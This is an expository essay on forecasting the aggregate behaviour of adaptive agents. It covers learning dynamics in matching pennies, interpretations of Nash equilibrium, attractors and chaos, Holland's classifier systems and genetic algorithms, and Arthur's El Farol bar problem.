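# Predicting the aggregate behaviour of learning agents that adapt to one another

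## Agents that adapt to one another, and what an equilibrium forecast claims

Traders in a market adjust to one another's behaviour, as do drivers on a road network and programs that set prices in online shops. The computer scientist John Holland used the term "complex adaptive system" for a system of many agents that adapt or learn as they interact. Economists and game theorists usually forecast the behaviour of such a system by looking for an equilibrium, a state in which no agent has a reason to change its behaviour. Holland, the economist Brian Arthur and others argued that the agents seldom settle into an equilibrium, but that their aggregate behaviour still shows regular patterns, some of which a forecaster can predict. Judging that argument requires some game theory and a clear understanding of what an equilibrium forecast claims.

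An *agent* is anything that chooses repeatedly among actions and has something at stake in the result, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Its *payoff* is a number that measures how good a result is for it. Its *strategy* is a rule that determines what it does in each situation it can distinguish. An agent with a *pure* strategy always takes the same action in a given situation, while one with a *mixed* strategy chooses at random, using a set probability for each action. A *learning rule* is the procedure by which an agent uses past results to make its next choice, so it can change the agent's strategy.

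### Matching pennies

Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them at the same moment. Even wins Odd's penny if the faces match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose Odd shows heads with probability q. If Even shows heads, Even wins a penny with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q, so the expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If Even shows tails, it is 1 − 2q. Even therefore does best by always showing heads when q is above 1/2 and always showing tails when q is below 1/2. The two actions have the same expected payoff only at q = 1/2. The signs are reversed for Odd. If Even shows heads with probability p, Odd's expected payoff is 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails, which are equal only at p = 1/2.

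No pair of pure strategies can last, because one player always loses and would win by switching to the other face. If one player mixes unevenly, the other does best by always playing one face, which gives the first player a reason to change. The game's only Nash equilibrium is therefore p = q = 1/2, where neither player can gain by changing alone. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines this equilibrium for any number of players as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy yields the highest payoff available against the strategies of the rest.

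Suppose Even wins seven pennies instead of one when both players show heads, and every other payoff, including Odd's loss, stays the same. If q is Odd's probability of heads, Even is now indifferent when 8q − 1 = 1 − 2q, which gives q = 1/5. Odd's probability of heads therefore falls from a half to a fifth, while Even still shows heads half the time, because in a mixed equilibrium each player's probabilities keep the *other* player indifferent. In laboratory games of this kind, people tend to depart from the equilibrium by favouring the action with the bigger prize.

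### Two players who respond to each other

Now the players learn by a very crude rule. Each assumes that the other will repeat its last move and chooses the best reply to it. Even therefore copies Odd's last face, and Odd shows the opposite of Even's last face. Both start with heads.

| Round | Even shows | Odd shows | Winner | Next, Even copies Odd | Next, Odd opposes Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
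| 1 | heads | heads | Even | heads | tails |
| 2 | heads | tails | Odd | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | tails | Even | tails | heads |
| 4 | tails | heads | Odd | heads | heads |
| 5 | heads | heads | Even | heads | tails |

Round 5 repeats round 1, and the same four rounds then repeat for ever. Each player has shown heads half the time and broken even, as in the equilibrium. But neither player is randomising, so anyone who worked out the rule could win a penny from either of them in every round.

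Longer memory slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If each player responds to whichever face the other showed more often in the last three rounds, the same four pairs appear in the same order, and each lasts two rounds. *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (2020) analyses the case of nine remembered rounds, where each pair lasts five rounds before the more common face in one player's memory changes and that player switches. It also reports that simulated learners with finite memory generally cycle in this game.

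The players also fail to reach the equilibrium if they shift their probabilities gradually instead of switching abruptly. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) writes Even's probability of heads as 1/2 + x and Odd's as 1/2 + y, so the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. Even's expected payoff is then 4xy and Odd's is −4xy. Even's payoff changes at the rate 4y as x increases, and Odd's changes at the rate −4x as y increases. If each player continuously adjusts their own probability at that rate, the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(4y) + 2y(−4x), which is zero, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. If they instead move in separate steps of 0.05 times the rate, the distance grows by about 2 per cent at every step.

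The learning rule matters as much as the game here. All the following cases have the same payoffs, but players learn to play half and half in only some of them. The recency-weighted learner in *Stochastic Stability*, which never drops an old round entirely, does not cycle. *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (2024) reports that replicator dynamics, a standard model in which actions that earn more than the average become more common, cycles around the equilibrium of matching pennies without reaching it. It also reports that if one player can condition on past play and the other cannot, the strategy of the player without memory converges to one half from any start. In a related model in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (2023), however, memory drives play away from the equilibrium.

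### Four claims in one forecast

Someone who forecasts that a group of agents will be in equilibrium is claiming that an equilibrium exists, that the agents will reach one, that it will be the predicted one, and that they will stay there.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. His proof defines a continuous map that takes any set of strategies, one for each player, and shifts each player's probabilities towards the actions that would do better than the player's current mix. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged, and Nash showed that this happens exactly when no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

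Brouwer's theorem does not show that players who apply Nash's map repeatedly will reach an equilibrium, even though the map looks very much like a learning rule. Suppose that in matching pennies Even starts by showing heads 70 per cent of the time and Odd 50 per cent. Applying the map repeatedly changes Even's and Odd's percentages to 70 and 36, then 50 and 28, then 35 and 28, then 26 and 50. After these four steps the players have moved half way round the equilibrium and are slightly farther from it than when they began.

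The other three claims are about behaviour, so proving that an equilibrium exists does not show whether they are true. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) state in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that the idea that agents adopt equilibrium strategies is a behavioural assumption, and that the empirical evidence for it is mixed.

People usually defend the assumption that players reach an equilibrium by saying informally that "the players will eventually get there", according to *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022). Nash himself had tried to give a better defence in a section of his doctoral thesis that did not appear in the published article, as Giocoli (2004) describes in *Nash Equilibrium*, a history of the concept. The section gives two interpretations of an equilibrium. In the first, it is the prediction that perfectly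 rational players who know the whole game would deduce for themselves. In the second, which Nash called "mass action", ordinary participants from large populations play the game repeatedly and gradually learn which actions have high payoffs. If they know each action's payoff, they will use only the best actions, and the average behaviour of the populations is then an equilibrium.

Giocoli thinks that the loss of this section deprived economists of a rigorous account of how equilibrium comes about, but this seems to overstate what the section offered. Jörgen Weibull quoted the passage at the Nobel seminar printed as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). It assumes from the start that each population uses each action with "a stable average frequency", but a learning theory has to establish whether frequencies become stable. Reinhard Selten was more guarded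 at the same seminar. He and Peter Hammerstein had shown, for a standard genetic model, that the process of natural selection and mutation must lead to a Nash equilibrium in the long run "if it converges at all". Neither argument establishes that a population will settle, only where it will be if it does.

Learners may also fail to reach an equilibrium that is *strict*, meaning that any player would lose by being the only one to change strategy. In matching pennies, by contrast, players at equilibrium are indifferent between their options. *Agentic Markets* (2025), a study of learning algorithms in markets, proves that even when a game has a single strict equilibrium, learners who follow the slope of their own payoff may fail to converge to it from some starting points.

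The claim about which equilibrium agents will reach fails in even simpler games. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, each gets 1; otherwise each loses 10. Nash's 1951 article includes a game with these payoffs, though without the drivers. It is an equilibrium for both to keep left, for both to keep right, or for each to toss a coin. Nothing in the payoffs favours left over right. For another game with several equilibria, Nash relied on observation, noting that empirical tests showed a tendency towards one of them. The difficulty grows in complicated games because, as Sanders and colleagues note, they typically have many equilibria and the time needed to compute even one rises exponentially with the size of the game.

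Agents that reach an equilibrium may not stay there. John Harsanyi observed at the Nobel seminar that a player in a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other strategies that are equally good replies. When Odd plays half heads and half tails, Even earns zero on average from any mix, so Even loses nothing by moving away from one half. But if Even drifts to 60 per cent heads, Odd gains by moving to tails, and the two start adjusting to each other again. Even a pure equilibrium can be fragile. In a game that Nash labelled an example of instability, both players get 1 if they both choose the first action and nothing otherwise. Both choosing the second action is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But if either player tries the first action just once in a thousand rounds, the other does better by switching to it for good.

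### Fixed points, cycles and chaos

Players need not come to rest at an equilibrium, but they may still end up in an *attractor*, a state or set of states that a system moves towards and then stays in. There are three main kinds of attractor.

A *fixed point* is a single state that does not change once the agents reach it. If the two drivers meet every day, and each becomes a little more likely to choose the side that worked, they end up at one of two fixed points, with both always driving on the left or both always driving on the right.

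A *limit cycle* is a loop of states that a system repeats forever and that draws in nearby paths. For example, if a simple thermostat turns the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 21, the room ends up in the same temperature cycle whether it starts cold or hot. The smooth circles of matching pennies are not limit cycles, because two players who start closer to the equilibrium stay on a smaller circle.

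*Chaos* is motion that follows an exact rule, stays within bounds, never repeats, and magnifies small differences in the starting point until they become large. One example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the results are 0.840 and 0.842 after one step, but 0.04 and 0.62 after ten. The rule involves no chance, but someone who knows the starting number to only two decimal places can't predict where it will be ten steps later.

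The number of changing quantities limits which of these behaviours can occur. With two quantities that change continuously, as in a game of two players with two actions each, paths cannot cross. Milionis and colleagues cite a century-old theorem that play must then approach a fixed point, a cycle, or some combination of the two. Chaos becomes possible with three or more quantities.

### What a forecast can be about

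A forecaster who gives up on one kind of forecast may still be able to make another. A *trajectory* forecast gives the exact sequence of states. It is easy to make for the players in the table, who will both show tails in round 103, but hopeless beyond a few steps in the chaotic example.

The average can often be forecast even when the trajectory cannot. In the chaotic example, the average number is one half for almost every starting value. The smooth learners in matching pennies show heads half the time over a full circle, though the two are never both at half and half at once. Milionis and colleagues point out that time averages can settle down even while play is periodic or chaotic, and a defender of equilibrium may fairly reply that the forecast was only ever about the average. Professional tennis gives that reply some support. Players' rates of winning points fit the equilibrium of a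 similar game between server and receiver, although they switch sides too often for their choices to be random.

But the average has to be checked case by case. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* (2024) studies two learners in a version of matching pennies whose payoffs vary periodically. Their average play matches the equilibrium when the payoff cycle is somewhat out of step with their own cycle, but if the two cycles are exactly synchronized, each one pushes the players a little farther from equilibrium and the average no longer matches. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) describes a three-player variant in which play from almost any start can approach a cycle where the players together earn more than they would at the equilibrium, so an equilibrium forecast of their earnings would be too low however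 long they played.

A forecast of the *distribution* gives how often each outcome occurs. In the chaotic example, one third of the numbers fall below a quarter, again for almost every starting point. If Even circles between 30 and 70 per cent heads, Even is above 64 per cent a quarter of the time. This matters to anyone who has to prepare for the extremes, because the average doesn't show how often they occur.

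The least detailed forecast is of the *regime*, the kind of behaviour that a range of conditions produces, such as settling, cycling or chaos. Sanders and colleagues compare this with using the Reynolds number, a ratio that helps engineers judge whether a flow is likely to be turbulent without tracing individual eddies. In their simulated games, two measurable conditions, or *control parameters*, determine the regime: how fast players forget relative to how sharply they favour the better action, and how far one player's gain is another's loss. Play settles at a single fixed point when players forget quickly, and becomes chaotic when they forget slowly and have opposed interests. The boundaries between regimes are fuzzy, and two games with the same parameter values can behave differently. Even so, forecasting the regime is close to what the economist Friedrich Hayek called a pattern prediction,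 a forecast of the kind of order that will appear but not its details.

Matching pennies is a favourable case for forecasting a trajectory, an average, a distribution or a regime, because it has only two players, two actions and simple learning rules. Real populations have far more agents, and their learning rules change as the agents use them. The central question is which of these four kinds of forecast remains possible when every agent is learning.

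## Holland's adaptive agent and why its rules keep changing

The players in matching pennies can change how often they show heads, but they can't add a new move. John Holland wanted to model agents that make up new rules as they go along. In the mid-1950s, at the University of Michigan, he came across Ronald Fisher's book on the mathematics of natural selection. In Husbands's *An Interview with John Holland*, he recalls seeing at once that he could program it.

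Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, names four features that economies, ecosystems, immune systems and other complex adaptive systems share:

- *Parallelism*: many agents send and receive signals at the same time.
- *Conditional action*: what an agent does usually depends on the signals it receives, so a modeller can write its behaviour as rules of the form "IF this signal is present, THEN do that".
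- *Modularity*: groups of rules work together as subroutines, which the agent can combine to handle an unfamiliar situation. Holland's biological example is the citric acid cycle, a loop of eight proteins that bacteria and elephants both use.
- *Adaptation*: the agents change over time, mostly in ways that improve their performance.

To adapt, an agent must solve two problems. The first, which Holland calls *credit assignment*, is working out which earlier actions led to success. Chess players, for example, learn whether they have won only at the end of a long game, and they can't tell from the result which early moves set up the win. The second, *rule discovery*, is finding better rules to replace those that have proved useless. Rules generated at random are no more likely to work than instructions inserted at random into a computer program.

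### An agent built from rules

Holland's formal agent is a *classifier system*, a program whose rules read signals from a shared list and post new signals to it. In his simplest version, every signal is a fixed-length string of 1s and 0s. With five positions, there are 32 possible signals.

Each rule has one or two conditions. A condition is a string of the same length as a signal, made up of 1s, 0s and the symbol #, which means "don't care". A signal satisfies a condition if it matches at every position where the condition has a 1 or a 0. The signal 10011 satisfies 1####, which requires only a 1 at the start, and 10#11, which allows either digit in the third position. It doesn't satisfy 0####, because its first digit is 1, or 10111, because its third digit is 0.

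The more # symbols a rule's condition has, the more general the rule is. The condition 1#### covers sixteen signals, 10#11 covers two and 10111 covers one. Holland writes a rule as its condition, a slash and the signal it posts, so 10#11/01100 means "if 10011 or 10111 is on the list, post 01100".

The agent also has *detectors*, which turn facts about its surroundings into signals, and *effectors*, which turn certain signals into actions such as moving. Its *reservoirs* represent needs such as food. They usually drain at a constant rate, and when one is nearly empty a warning signal keeps appearing on the list. The agent's performance is how well it keeps its reservoirs filled, so the modeller needn't invent a separate score.

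The program repeats a cycle of eight steps:

1. The detectors add signals from the environment to the list.
2. All the rules check all the signals, to determine which rules have their conditions satisfied.
3. The program clears the list.
4. The satisfied rules compete, and the winners post their signals.
5. The program adjusts the strengths of the winning rules.
6. A genetic algorithm breeds new rules to replace weak ones.
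7. The environment changes, partly because of the agent's own actions.
8. The program returns to step 1.

Because of step 3, a signal lasts for only one turn unless a winning rule posts it again. Several rules can win in the same turn, so the agent can combine a few general rules to form a response instead of needing a special rule for every situation.

### How early rules earn credit

Holland solves the credit assignment problem by treating the rules as traders in a market. Each rule has a *strength*, a number meant to reflect how much it has contributed in the past, and it bids an amount based on that strength. The highest bidders post their signals. The program subtracts each winner's bid from the winner's strength and adds it to the strength of the rules whose signals satisfied the winner's conditions. A rule also gains strength when its signal sets off an action that fills a reservoir.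 Holland calls this procedure the *bucket brigade*, a term for a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that three rules lead an agent to food:

- Rule A is 10#11/01100. It responds to the smell of food, which the detectors report as 10011.
- Rule B is 011##/00110. It responds to A's signal.
- Rule C is 0011#/11000. It responds to B's signal, and its own signal makes the agent eat.

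Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, and each meal adds 20 to C's strength. At the first meal, A gives up 10 for acting on the detectors' signal, which no other rule receives. B then gives 10 to A, and C gives 10 to B and gains 20 from the food.

| Strength after | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Meal 1 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
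| Meal 2 | 100 | 101 | 119 |
| Meal 3 | 100.1 | 102.8 | 127.1 |

Only C gains from the first meal. At the second meal C bids 11 instead of 10, so B gains, and at the third B bids more, so A gains. Credit has then reached A, the rule that made the meal possible, and the program didn't need to record the chain or trace it backwards. If nothing else changes, all three strengths approach 200, where each rule receives exactly as much as it bids.

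Now suppose the strengths have reached 200 when a competing agent learns to take half of the food, so each meal is worth only 10. C falls to 190 after the next meal, B starts to fall one meal later, and A one meal after that. All three head towards 100, and on the way down another chain of rules may start to outbid them. The agent's behaviour would then change because a different agent had learned something.

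Forrest and Mitchell (2016), both former doctoral students of Holland, say that the bucket brigade combined with a genetic algorithm anticipated many ideas in modern reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. They single out temporal-difference methods, which, like the bucket brigade, learn from the difference between successive predictions of reward instead of waiting for the final result.

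### Breeding new rules

The bucket brigade can only rank rules the agent already has. To produce new ones, Holland used a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on breeding that he had developed in the 1960s. His 1992 magazine article *Genetic Algorithms* explains how it works. The program lines up two strong strings, picks a random place to cut them, and swaps the parts on one side of the cut. This is called *crossover*, after the similar exchange between chromosomes.

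Suppose that the strong rules 10#11/01100 and 1#0##/01011 are the parents, and that the cut falls after the third position:

| | Before the cut | After the cut | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 10# | 11/01100 | 10#11/01100 |
| Parent 2 | 1#0 | ##/01011 | 1#0##/01011 |
| Offspring 1 | 10# | ##/01011 | 10###/01011 |
| Offspring 2 | 1#0 | 11/01100 | 1#011/01100 |

Both offspring still respond to 10011, as their parents did. The second also responds to 11011, which previously only Parent 2 covered, but it gives Parent 1's response. This combination is new, though each half has already worked in a parent rule. The program also flips roughly one symbol in 10,000 at random. Holland did not expect these mutations to make much progress by themselves, but they keep the population from becoming too uniform to evolve further.

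Holland calls the short combinations that rules inherit *building blocks*. Crossover is less likely to split a combination whose symbols are close together. In a string of six symbols, only one of the five possible cuts separates the first two symbols, whereas all five separate the first from the last. Useful combinations of neighbouring symbols are therefore more likely to survive and spread.

All this assumes that building blocks that were useful in the past will be useful in new but similar situations. Holland states this assumption in a 1992 passage reproduced on the quotation page *john holland collected quotes* (2020). It is reasonable when the environment does not adapt to the agent, but much less safe when opponents learn. In matching pennies, a habit of showing heads wins only until the other player notices it, and the more reliably it has won, the more reason the other player has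 to look for it.

New rules replace the weakest existing rules but start with less strength than their parents, so according to the 1992 article they affect behaviour only when no strong rule fits the situation. The system also tends to develop broad rules first and exceptions later. An agent might start with a rule for 1#### and then acquire a stronger one for 10#11, while the broad rule continues to handle everything else that begins with 1. Holland calls this a default hierarchy.

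Holland told Husbands that classifier systems were in a way the origin of agent-based modelling at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre in New Mexico. Economists there, including Brian Arthur, began using them, and Arthur and Holland later helped build an artificial stock market with adaptive traders.

### From "never" to "rarely"

In his 1992 essay "Complex Adaptive Systems", quoted in *John H Holland* (2020), a page of quotations, Holland argues against equilibrium on the grounds that agents who keep revising their rules put one another in "perpetually novel surroundings". As a result, he says, their aggregate behaviour is usually far from optimal, and standard theories are of little help because they concentrate on optimal end-points and these systems "never get there".

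Agents can also disrupt one another just by changing what they expect. Psych Safety's *Complex Adaptive Systems*, a summary of the essay, reports Holland's example in which people anticipate an oil shortage and prices rise whether or not it ever comes. The essay treats anticipation as the feature that most clearly distinguishes complex adaptive systems from merely complicated ones. Anticipation is not one of the four features in the 2006 paper, but that paper does describe an agent's rules as hypotheses about its environment and the other agents in it.

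By 2006 Holland had softened his claim, writing that agents "rarely reach equilibrium" and that optima and steady states are "at best, short-lived". He argues that conditional action, regular innovation and perpetual novelty together disrupt the formation of attractors. The new claim is easier to defend, since a single settled system would refute "never" but not "rarely". It is also harder to test, because testing it requires counting the systems that settle and those that don't, and Holland doesn't provide a count.

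The 1992 version also conflates an optimum with an equilibrium. The two drivers on the narrow road are in a Nash equilibrium if both toss a coin, but each then loses 4.5 on average. A population can therefore stay at an equilibrium that is far from optimal, so showing that its behaviour is far from optimal doesn't show that it is still changing.

In 2006 Holland wrote that chaotic effects are "only occasionally influential", because agents keep updating their information, much as weather forecasters do. Frequent observations stop a forecaster's small errors from growing into large ones. But the analogy is weak, because an agent that revises its rules changes what the other agents are trying to predict, while a new forecast doesn't change the weather. In some of the simulated games that Sanders and colleagues studied, learning itself produced chaos.

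### Do changing rules keep the total from settling?

Holland claims only that his three causes disrupt attractors in combination, so each needs to be examined separately. Conditional action alone can't disrupt them. A thermostat follows two IF/THEN rules, yet the room's temperature settles into a cycle. Conditional rules make a system harder to describe with the differential equations that Holland was criticising, but the system may still settle.

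In Holland's design, new rules begin weak and mostly take effect in situations that no strong rule covers. An agent in familiar surroundings can therefore keep breeding rules regularly without changing what it does. The bucket brigade also allows rule strengths to settle. In the illustration above, they would have stayed close to 200 if the competitor had not arrived.

The argument therefore depends mostly on perpetual novelty, and this part of it is close to circular. The agents keep changing because their surroundings are new, and those changes keep the surroundings new. This could continue indefinitely. But if most agents happened to stop changing for a while, the others would face familiar situations and have less reason to change, so stability could also sustain itself. Which happens depends on the game and the learning rule, so the argument shows that endless change is possible, but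 not that it is usual.

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999) tested whether agents who reason from limited information have an equilibrium that a forecaster could predict. They simulated a simple market economy in which each agent evolved its own models of its surroundings. An earlier simulation had varied around a stable point, but theirs did not converge. This is good evidence that Holland's mechanism can keep a population from settling, though it comes from one simulated economy with one way of evolving the agents' models.

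A larger gap in the argument is that individual agents can keep changing while their total stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a market has 1,000 traders, and that every month 20 per cent of the buyers become sellers and 5 per cent of the sellers become buyers. If there are 200 buyers, 40 of them leave and 40 of the 800 sellers replace them, so the number stays at 200. After a year, only about 14 of the original 200 will have been buyers throughout.

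The number 200 is also an attractor. If the market starts with 600 buyers, it has 500 after one month and 425 after two, and the gap to 200 shrinks by a quarter each month. An equilibrium forecast of the total would be right even though hardly any individual stays put.

Holland could reply that the example holds the rates of switching fixed, whereas he was interested in agents that invent new rules. If a new trading rule spreads and buyers become half as likely to leave, the total starts moving towards 333. If agents keep inventing such rules, the total could keep moving for ever. But the new rules must change the rates of switching, and many may not, because a new rule often does much the same job as the one it replaces.

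Fixed points, cycles and chaotic attractors describe learning quite well when players choose among a fixed set of actions, as in matching pennies. *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology*, a 2026 review, reports a broader version of Holland's complaint, that fixed points and attractors don't adequately capture how agents learn and adapt. This overstates the problem, but the complaint is more convincing when the set of actions is growing.

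### What Holland thought could be known

In 1993, Holland wrote that the term "complex adaptive system" reflected an intuition that general principles govern all such systems, and that much of the work at Santa Fe aimed to turn this intuition into fact. Forrest and Mitchell say the most controversial question about his work is whether anyone can show, by experiment or mathematics, that adaptive systems really follow the principles he proposed.

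Holland expected complex adaptive systems to contain recurring building blocks, so that a system could be new as a whole but made of familiar parts. Similarly, chess players constantly reach positions that nobody has seen before, but they recognise forks and pins in them.

Building blocks also form levels. For example, departments make up companies, and companies make up economic sectors. Holland's *Complex Adaptive Systems: A Primer* claims that competition takes longer to resolve at higher levels, so world economies change much more slowly than the departments of a company. If so, a forecaster may be able to treat the higher level as fixed for a time, even though the primer describes these systems as always far from equilibrium.

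Holland's main tool was the *exploratory model*, a computer program that runs a few mechanisms together to see what they can produce. He compared it to a thought experiment in physics and said that it defines "possibilities not actualities". Forrest and Mitchell use the stock market to contrast it with a statistical model, which might describe the pattern of booms and busts accurately without showing how individual decisions to buy and sell produce it. An exploratory model starts from those decisions. If booms and busts appear, the modeller learns that the mechanism is sufficient to produce them, but not that it is the one operating in real markets, since a different mechanism might also produce them.

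The most ambitious of these models was Echo, which Holland and his collaborators developed in the 1990s. It relied on *tags*, markers that agents carried so that other agents could identify and respond to them. A classifier system uses tags to link rules. Each tag is a part of a signal that satisfies the conditions of several related rules, much as the header on an internet message determines where the message goes. For example, if every signal starting with 11 concerns food, then rules whose conditions start with 11 will act together as a module.

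According to Forrest and Mitchell, each run of Echo began with a single minimal agent. Its descendants evolved tags and preferences, which they used to acquire resources and to form trading relationships, symbiotic groups and food chains. Some evolved mimicry and deceived their competitors. When the runs stabilised, the populations showed several patterns found in nature, most famously the Preston curve, in which most species are rare.

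Echo supports Holland's view that simple mechanisms can generate a recognisable pattern that nobody built in. It fits less well with his view of equilibrium, because the pattern appeared once the runs had stabilised. Agents may well have continued to be born and die, but the distribution of common and rare species was regular enough to compare with real ecosystems. A forecast that most species would be rare would have been correct, even if the forecaster didn't know which ones.

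Holland also thought that complex adaptive systems have *lever points*, places where a small intervention has a large and lasting effect. His standard example is a vaccine, since one injection can change an immune system for years. In his 1995 book, he wrote only that "it would appear" that such points exist (quoted in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Hidden order*, 2014). In a 2006 paper, he claimed that every carefully studied complex adaptive system had them, but admitted that there was no theory of where or how to look for them. Without one, people can identify a lever point only after an intervention has worked, so the claim is of little use for prediction.

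He made a similar admission about *open-ended evolution*, in which a system that starts out simple keeps developing more diverse interactions. In 2006 he wrote that all complex adaptive systems seem to evolve this way, but that no computer model yet did. Echo became more diverse for a while and then stabilised, which may be why he didn't count it as an exception.

Recent work gives no clear reason to think this has changed. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) presents a model called Stability-Driven Assembly, in which random interactions create variety, and the longer-lasting results become more common and so more likely to take part in further interactions. The paper states that its results do not by themselves establish open-ended evolution "in its strongest sense". Holland's statement therefore seems to hold at least in that sense, although another model may have succeeded.

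*Evolutionary Systems Thinking* also argues that the important question about a model is whether its range of possible behaviour is fixed in advance or can be changed by structures that arise along the way, not whether it reaches equilibrium. A classifier system with five-position signals has 243 possible conditions and 32 possible signals, which allows 7,776 different one-condition rules. The genetic algorithm can only move among these rules, even when a rule is new to the agent, so a forecaster could in principle list every rule that will ever appear. Nobody can write such a list beforehand for an economy in which people invent new products and new kinds of firm.

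## Crowds that must guess their own size: the El Farol bar and the minority game

Brian Arthur wanted an example of a problem that people cannot solve by logic, and he found one at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. The evening was pleasant only if the bar wasn't too full. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. Those who expect fewer than 60 people go, and those who expect more than 60 stay at home. They can't confer, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

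If a newspaper forecasts that 40 people will come and everybody believes it, all 100 go and the bar is packed. If it forecasts 80, nobody goes. Everyone goes when the forecast is below 60 and no one goes when it is above 60, so a forecast that everyone believes becomes false because they act on it.

Thinking harder about what other people will do doesn't help someone decide whether to go to the bar. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, contrasts this kind of problem with a contest to guess two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses between 0 and 100. Nobody should guess above 67, so nobody should guess above 44, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. At the bar, the same kind of reasoning alternates between going and staying at home. Someone who expects the others to go should stay at home, but if everyone thinks so, the bar will be empty, and then they should go.

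The game has Nash equilibria, so Arthur's conclusion that the problem has no deductively rational solution is too strong. In one kind of equilibrium, 59 people always go and 41 never do. None of the 59 would rather stay home, and anyone who joined them would make the bar crowded. But there are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose the 59, and nothing in the payoffs favours one over another. In another equilibrium, everyone goes with the same probability, near 0.6. Publishing a forecast of that probability would not make it false, provided that people did randomise.

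Kets points out that, in a simpler version of the problem, players could deduce the randomising equilibrium from the fact that they are all in the same position. But they could earn more by outguessing the others, so they have a reason to look for patterns in past play, as Arthur's agents do.

### Arthur's forecasters

Arthur argued that people in complicated situations reason *inductively*. They notice patterns, form simple hypotheses, act on the one that has worked best, and drop it once it has failed often enough. In his model, each hypothesis is a *predictor*, a rule that turns past attendance into a forecast for next week. He illustrates this with an invented record that ends 76, 40, 56, 22, 35. Some of his predictors would give these forecasts:

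| Predictor | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | go |
| Same as two weeks ago | 22 | go |
| Same as five weeks ago | 76 | stay at home |
| Last week's number reflected around 50 | 65 | stay at home |
| Always 67 | 67 | stay at home |

Arthur made many copies of several dozen predictors and gave each agent a random set of them, for example 6, 12 or 23. Each week an agent acts on its most accurate predictor so far, which Arthur calls its *active* predictor. When the agents learn the actual attendance, they update the record of every predictor they hold, including those they didn't use. Only the initial assignment of predictors is random. The agents keep the same predictors forever and change only which one they follow, whereas Holland's genetic algorithm replaces weak rules.

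In the simulations, mean attendance always converged to 60. Cycles soon disappeared, because agents who noticed that the bar was full every third week stayed home that week. On average, 40 per cent of the active predictors forecast more than 60 people and 60 per cent fewer. The individual predictors in use kept changing, and Arthur compared the result to a forest that keeps its outline while its trees change.

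The mean attendance of 60 and the 40/60 split among forecasts are the same result. An agent goes when its active predictor forecasts attendance below 60, so attendance equals the number of such forecasts.

Arthur explained the split by supposing that 70 per cent of the forecasts stayed above 60 for a long time. Only 30 people would then come each week, so predictors that forecast about 30 would become the most accurate, and more agents would follow them and go. He admitted that making this argument exact "appears to be non-trivial". The argument also requires predictors that cover a reasonable range. If they could only forecast numbers below 60, everyone would go every week.

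Arthur left readers to work out what would happen if all the agents had the same predictors. They would all follow the same one, so either all 100 people would come or nobody would. Mean attendance would still be 60 if everyone came three weeks in five. A forecast of the mean can therefore be correct even when the crowd coordinates very badly.

### The equilibrium behind the average

Arthur noted that, if the problem is treated as a game of prediction, forecasting attendance above 60 with probability 0.4 and below 60 with probability 0.6 is a mixed Nash equilibrium. He couldn't explain how agents with such crude rules came close to it.

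In *The Interplay between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, Eduardo Zambrano (2004) wrote the bar problem as a game, computed its mixed equilibria, and argued analytically that Arthur's procedure produces a distribution of attendance similar to those the equilibria predict. Agents randomise in these equilibria, which would explain why attendance looks random in a program that uses no randomness after assigning agents their predictors. On this account, equilibrium analysis is useful for understanding the bar, even though no agent plays an equilibrium strategy.

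The equilibrium attendance depends on how much people mind a crowd, which Arthur's model leaves out. If a crowded evening is as bad as a pleasant one is good, compared with staying at home, the randomising equilibrium has a mean attendance of about 59. If a crowded evening is nine times as bad as a pleasant one is good, people are indifferent between going and staying at home only if the bar is crowded one time in ten, and the mean falls to about 53. Arthur's agents would behave the same way in both cases, because they only compare their forecast with 60.

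### Forecasts that evolve

Arthur expected critics to say that his agents' predictors were "clunky". He wrote that he "would be surprised" if more open-ended and intelligent predictions changed the results qualitatively.

Fogel and colleagues tested this in the simulation that also bears on Holland's claim about equilibrium. They gave each of the 100 agents ten *autoregressive* models, which forecast next week's attendance as a constant plus a weighted sum of attendance in the previous one to ten weeks. Before every decision, each agent bred its models for ten generations. In each generation, every model produced one offspring with slightly different weights and sometimes one week more or less of history. The agent then kept the ten of these twenty models that best fitted the last 12 weeks. After the tenth generation, it acted on the best model's forecast.

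They ran 300 trials of 982 weeks each. Attendance averaged over all the trials swung widely for about 50 weeks and then steadied. From week 101 on, mean attendance was 56.3, which differs from 60 by more than chance can explain. In a typical trial the standard deviation was 17.6, and no trial converged to 60.

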